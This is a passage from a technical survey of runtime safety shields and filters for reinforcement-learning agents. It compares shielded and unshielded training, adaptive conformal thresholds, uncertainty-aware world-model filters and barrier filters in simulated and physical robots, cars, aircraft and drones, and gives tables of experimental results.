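Könighofer and colleagues tested this in 2022 with neural-network agents whose rewards encouraged them to cut off the other snake. After training, each agent played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with one. Two of the agents received a penalty of 100 points for every blocked action.

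| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield with a 1% risk limit | 698 | 906 |
| Same shield, plus penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Shield with a 50% risk limit, plus penalties | 741 | 925 |

When tested with a shield, the agents performed about equally well. When tested without one, every agent that had trained with a shield performed worse and collided more often than the agent that had trained without one. The penalties reduced this difference but didn't eliminate it. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that a penalty for an action that might lead to a collision several moves later is harder to learn from than the collision itself. Another possible reason is that shielded agents get no practice in the dangerous positions that follow a mistake, so they play badly in them.

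Training without a shield doesn't reliably teach safety. In a slippery grid world with lava, Pranger and Könighofer found that an unshielded agent earned a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training. Agents with shields set to risk limits of 1% and 0.1% rarely fell in and earned high rewards early.

The 2024 drone experiments show how much the size of the penalty matters. Each time the shield corrected an action, the agent lost reward equal to the squared size of the correction multiplied by the weight in the table.

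| Training | Score with the shield | Score without it | Training steps that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| Shield, weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
| Shield, weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Shield, weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
| Shield, weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

With a small weight, the drone could hardly fly without the shield. With a weight of 10, its average score stayed the same, although results varied widely between runs. All of these policies, including those that scored well, sometimes broke the limits without the shield, though less often with larger weights. None broke them with the shield in the final tests.

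In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) separate the effect of the shield from that of the penalty. They trained a simulated point robot to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls, and tested each version in 1,000 random layouts. Their penalty grows with how much a proposed action violates the barrier condition and how far it is from the corrected action.

| Training | Success with the shield | Success without it |
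|---|---|---|
| Neither shield nor penalty | not tested | 51.4% |
| Shield only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Shield and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

Once the shield was removed, the agent trained with only the shield did worse than the agent trained with neither the shield nor the penalty. PPO had credited its unsafe proposals with the rewards the corrected actions earned, so training did not discourage them. The penalty accounts for nearly all the safety that remained without the shield, since the difference between 91.9% and 92.7% is small enough to be chance. Adding random disturbances to the robot's motion widened the gap to 87.6% against 91.7%, so the shield may help under those conditions. The shield also prevented collisions during training, which the penalty alone did not.

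Even the best of these agents failed in about 7% of layouts without the shield, compared with 1% with it. Yang and colleagues nevertheless used the combined training for a physical humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, and ran it without a shield. The robot steered around obstacles when commanded to walk into them and climbed 30-centimetre steps on which a robot trained without the shield and penalty stumbled. These demonstrations show that the behaviour carries over to hardware but don't measure how often it fails. *HULK* (2026) applies the same kind of training to a humanoid that walks while exerting force on objects, and also removes the shield after training. The paper states that the resulting policy does not inherit the barrier's safety guarantee.

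## Tests under changed conditions and faulty inputs

A shield can still work when a change in conditions makes the policy it protects unsafe. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, trained a policy to move a simulated cart while keeping a pole on it upright. The policy stayed safe in runs of 200 steps, the length used in training, but almost every state it visited in runs of 1,000 steps was unsafe. With a shield, it visited no unsafe states at either length.

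Bastani's shield, like the rollout shield of Oh and colleagues, accepted an action only if the backup policy could then bring the simulated system safely to rest. This check doesn't depend on the length of the run or on what the policy has learned, but it requires a correct model of the dynamics and an accurate reading of the current state. A learned shield also needs the situation to resemble its training data.

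### Three causes of new errors

Suppose a network learned the car's barrier only from speeds up to 4. At a speed of 8, it extrapolates. If its output is too high, the shield misses unsafe actions, and if it is too low, the shield raises false alarms.

The dynamics model can also be wrong. Suppose the road is wet, so the car slides one extra cell whenever it moves. At (4, 2) the shield still allows the car to hold its speed, which takes it to (1, 2). Even if the car then brakes to a speed of 1, it moves two cells and hits the wall. If the brakes work better than the model predicts, the shield instead blocks some actions that are safe.

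Finally, the observation can be wrong. Accelerating at speed 2 requires six free cells. If the sensor reports six when there are four, even a shield with a perfect barrier accepts the unsafe acceleration. If it reports four when there are six, the shield raises a false alarm.

### Treating unfamiliar predictions as unsafe

A world model can make a plausible but false prediction when it lacks data. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give the example of a model trained on images that never showed a simulated car entering a certain danger zone. When the car headed into the zone, the model predicted that the car would reappear somewhere safe. The predicted state looked normal, so a check of that state alone would have missed the error.

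Their method, UNISafe, checks the transition instead. It trains five to ten small networks to predict the next latent from the current latent and the action. If the predictions differ by more than the randomness each network expects, the method counts the transition as a failure. The safety value accounts for these failures, so the shield can steer away before the robot reaches an unfamiliar situation.

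Conformal calibration on held-out runs sets the threshold for disagreement. In the simulations, at least 95% of familiar runs should have no more than 5% of their transitions above this threshold. This limits false alarms but not misses, because the designer has no examples of situations outside the data.

At each step, the shield chooses among three responses:

1. If the predicted safety value is high enough, it accepts the proposed action.
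2. If the value is too low but the networks agree on the outcome of the backup action, it takes the backup action.
3. If they disagree about the backup action too, it halts the robot so that a person can intervene.

Seo and colleagues first tested UNISafe on a simulated car that moves at constant speed and can only steer. The training data contained 50 random runs and 1,000 expert runs that avoided all unsafe states. A filter based only on known failures misclassified 30% of unsafe states as safe, while UNISafe misclassified 5%. From 181 difficult starting states, 63% of runs were safe with the first filter and 82% with UNISafe. With 500 random runs in the data, the two filters were equally accurate, so UNISafe helps mainly when the data contain few failures.

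The filter's accuracy depends heavily on its threshold. In a version with no failures in the data, the calibrated filter missed 5% of unsafe states and refused 7% of safe ones. With the threshold raised by 0.3, it missed 56% of unsafe states.

In a harder simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table shows the results from 1,000 starting positions.

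| Filter | Success | Failure | Neither | Actions filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with a simpler measure of disagreement | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The simpler measure doesn't separate a lack of data from ordinary randomness. It prevented slightly more failures but left far more runs unfinished.

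Seo and colleagues also tested the filters on a physical arm playing Jenga. They replayed 50 recorded runs in which the tower had fallen. It fell again in 82% of the replays with the filter for known failures and in 8% with UNISafe. The 95% confidence interval for the 8% figure is about 2% to 19%. Because the tower fell in every recorded run, the comparison measures missed failures but provides little information about false alarms.

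In a few demonstrations on the arm, the shield kept working when the target block had a new colour and halted the arm when the scene looked very different from the training images. Halting is a reasonable last resort for an arm that can stand still, but a drone in flight would need another safe response.

### A threshold that changes during use

UNISafe fixes its threshold before the robot starts work. In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai instead adjust the threshold at every step. Their method, Adaptive Conformal Filtering (ACoFi), compares the learned safety score of each action with an updated score computed after the next observation. If the first score was higher, it overestimated the action's safety by the difference.

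The shield accepts a proposed action only if its score exceeds a base threshold by a margin qₜ. The method sets qₜ so that a share αₜ of past overestimates were larger. If the newest overestimate is larger than the margin, the step counts as an error and errₜ = 1. Otherwise errₜ = 0. The update is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ),

where α is the target error rate and λ the step size. The car experiments used α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05. An error then lowers αₜ by 0.04, which tends to widen the margin, and every other step raises αₜ by 0.01.

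When αₜ gets close to 0, the margin becomes infinite. The backup policy takes over, and no overestimate can exceed the margin, so αₜ never falls below −0.04. Adding up the updates over T steps gives

number of errors = αT + (α₁ − αₜ₌ₜₒₜ)/λ, where αₜ₌ₜₒₜ is the value after the last update.

If α₁ is also 0.2, the number of errors is at most 0.2T + 4.8, or 204 in 1,000 steps. The argument needs no assumption about the data, so it holds even if conditions change.

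But the bound doesn't limit when the errors occur. After 80 steps without an error, αₜ has risen from 0.2 to 1, and it can then take about 25 consecutive errors to force a switch to the backup policy. One wrong decision may cause a crash. An error also isn't the same as a crash, because the method compares two learned scores and both can be wrong.

The table shows the average number of violations per run. A violation is a step on which the learned safety value is below its limit, whether or not the car hits anything. All tests are simulations, with about 600 steps per run for the steering car and 1,000 for the Safety Gymnasium car.

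| Test | No filter | Fixed threshold | ACoFi, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering car, training conditions | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Steering car, random speed changes | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Steering car, random steering changes | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Steering car, both changes | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Safety Gymnasium car | 287.2 | 140.1 | 36.0 |

In Safety Gymnasium, ACoFi used the backup policy about as often as the fixed-threshold filter did, so its advantage came from better timing. Both filters reduced the number of goals the car reached per run, from 5.9 without a filter to about 1.2.

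The update also lowers αₜ by the same amount whether an error leads to a near miss or a disaster. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (Wu, Ong and colleagues, 2026) replaces errₜ with errₜ(1 + βc), where c is the cost of the resulting violation, from 0 to 1, and β is a weight. With β = 10 and the values of α and λ above, an error that causes a violation of cost 0.5 lowers αₜ by 0.29 instead of 0.04.

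Wu and colleagues prove that the long-run violation rate is at most α and the average cost at most α/β. The proof assumes that, however large the margin becomes, the controller can find an action whose predicted safety exceeds it. In a simulated mountain-car task with α = 0.1, their rule reduced violations from 6.0% to 1.5% of steps and average cost by about four fifths, but slightly reduced task performance.

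### Comparing predictions with observations

UNISafe and ACoFi can both fail to detect that the world model is wrong. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) showed this with a simulated steering car that moved 1.5 times as fast in a slippery area. The training data included no such area.

The networks in UNISafe had all learned the normal speed, so their predictions still matched and the car crashed. ACoFi detected no overestimate for several steps after its car entered the slippery area, and that car crashed too. ACoFi's safety scores came from training on the faulty world model, so two scores could match even though both were wrong.

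Cao and Bansal measure the model's error directly. Their method works as follows:

1. Encode the new camera image and measure the distance between this latent and the one that the world model predicted.
2. Use recent distances and the adaptive update to set a radius around the next predicted latent.
3. Search within that radius for the latent with the lowest safety value.
4. Switch to the backup policy if that value is too low.

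A limit on the radius keeps the search from going too far into latents that don't correspond to anything real. In the slippery area, the distance rose immediately, the radius grew, and the backup policy steered the car away in time.

They also simulated an arm that had to move a globe past a vase. The new method had the fewest failures when the world model made only its ordinary errors. When the researchers delayed the observations or changed the model's time step, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often stalled because it classified so many states as unfamiliar. The new method completed the task most often under these changes.

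The hardware test used a physical arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The researchers compared four filters on 20 successful and 20 failed recordings in each of three conditions, a total of 480 runs:

- Under familiar conditions, all four filters rescued a substantial number of the failing runs.
- When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the dustpan, UNISafe and the new method still rescued many runs. ACoFi and the filter for known failures rescued few.
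- When the observations were ten steps old, or about two thirds of a second, the best of the other filters rescued half as many runs as the new method.

These results are better evidence than the method's theorem. With the hardware settings, the theorem gives 75% confidence that the model's error exceeds the radius on at most a fraction 0.45 + 17/T of the steps in a run of T steps. It also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may be false once the filter intervenes. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the method can become more cautious only after observing a prediction error.

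Another approach is to expose the safety critic to disturbances during training. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) trained a critic to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot would fall within a set number of steps. They stored unsafe examples separately so that training would keep using them after falls became rare. The robot had fewer catastrophic failures under pushes, noisy actions and changes in terrain than it did with PPO trained under varied conditions or with a learned one-step barrier. Predicting further ahead helped prevent delayed falls, but it could make the shield too cautious in new conditions.

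### Deliberately altered images

Small changes to a camera image can cause a neural network to misjudge a vehicle's position. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) defends against such changes with the bound propagation described earlier for verifying networks. At every step, the filter computes a range of states that must contain the true one if the alteration stays below a known size and the network's error on unaltered images is also bounded. It accepts an action only if the action is safe in every state in the range.

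Suppose the car's sensor reads six free cells and could be wrong by up to two. The true number is between four and eight, so the shield blocks the car from accelerating at speed 2. This prevents a miss if only four cells are free, but it is a false alarm if six are free.

Rober and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a runway. When the images were altered, the aircraft left the runway without the filter but stayed on it with the filter. Each decision with the filter took about 0.03 seconds.

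The safety proof applies to systems with one control input, such as the rudder angle, if the same direction of control helps in every dangerous state within the range of possible states. If the images were so ambiguous that the aircraft could be near either edge, steering away from one edge might take it off the other. Computing the safety values also becomes exponentially harder as the number of state variables grows, so the method suits small systems.

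### A barrier filter that did not prevent near-collisions

Even a correct worst-case state doesn't help if the shield judges actions badly. Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, found this in simulated city air traffic with about 65 drones per episode. The drones fly fixed routes and avoid each other by slowing down, holding their speed or accelerating. The policy had learned to do this with accurate satellite positions, but in the tests, errors in position and speed made other drones look further away or slower to approach.

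The researchers estimated the most dangerous traffic state consistent with the faulty readings and used it in two filters. The action filter replaced the policy's action if that action violated a barrier condition in the estimated state. The observation filter instead gave the policy the estimated state as input and did not change its action.

The action filter did not measurably change the number of near-collisions (encounters closer than 100 metres). It changed relatively few actions at most settings. At the most cautious setting, it changed nearly all of them when position errors were small, but safety still didn't improve.

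The observation filter reduced near-collisions by 90%. The table shows the number per episode, averaged over 100 episodes.

| Severity of the errors | No filter | Observation filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (accurate readings) | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 1 (worst) | 0.67 | 0.08 |

Zongo and Wei attribute the difference to each filter's time horizon. The barrier condition covers only the next second, so the action filter can interrupt the longer sequences of speed changes that the policy has learned for resolving an encounter over many seconds. When the researchers gave the drones' closing speed much more weight in the barrier, the filter intervened in harmless encounters and safety was worse than with no filter.

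The barrier itself is also flawed. Zongo and Wei designed it by hand as

h = (distance)² − 100² − w · distance · closing speed,

for two drones flying directly towards each other or one behind the other, where w is the weight on closing speed. Take w = 5 seconds, one of the values they tested. Suppose a drone flying at 36 metres per second is 200 metres behind one flying at 7.5, both within the permitted speeds. The closing speed is 28.5 metres per second, so h = 1,500 and the barrier marks the state safe.

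The rear drone can slow by only about 2.57 metres per second at each one-second step. Even if it brakes at every step, the gap shrinks by another 144 metres, to 56 metres. Unless the drone in front speeds up, a near-collision is unavoidable. This h therefore doesn't meet the main requirement for a control barrier function, which is that some available action always keeps h at 0 or above. A valid barrier, or one trained together with the policy, might have worked better.

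The observation filter has no safety guarantee of its own, because it relies on the policy to respond well to the corrected state. It also needs a realistic limit on the position errors, and near-collisions stayed frequent when the researchers set this limit too low. With accurate readings, the correction seems to have caused harm, although the increase from 0.02 to 0.08 is only about six more near-collisions in 100 episodes.
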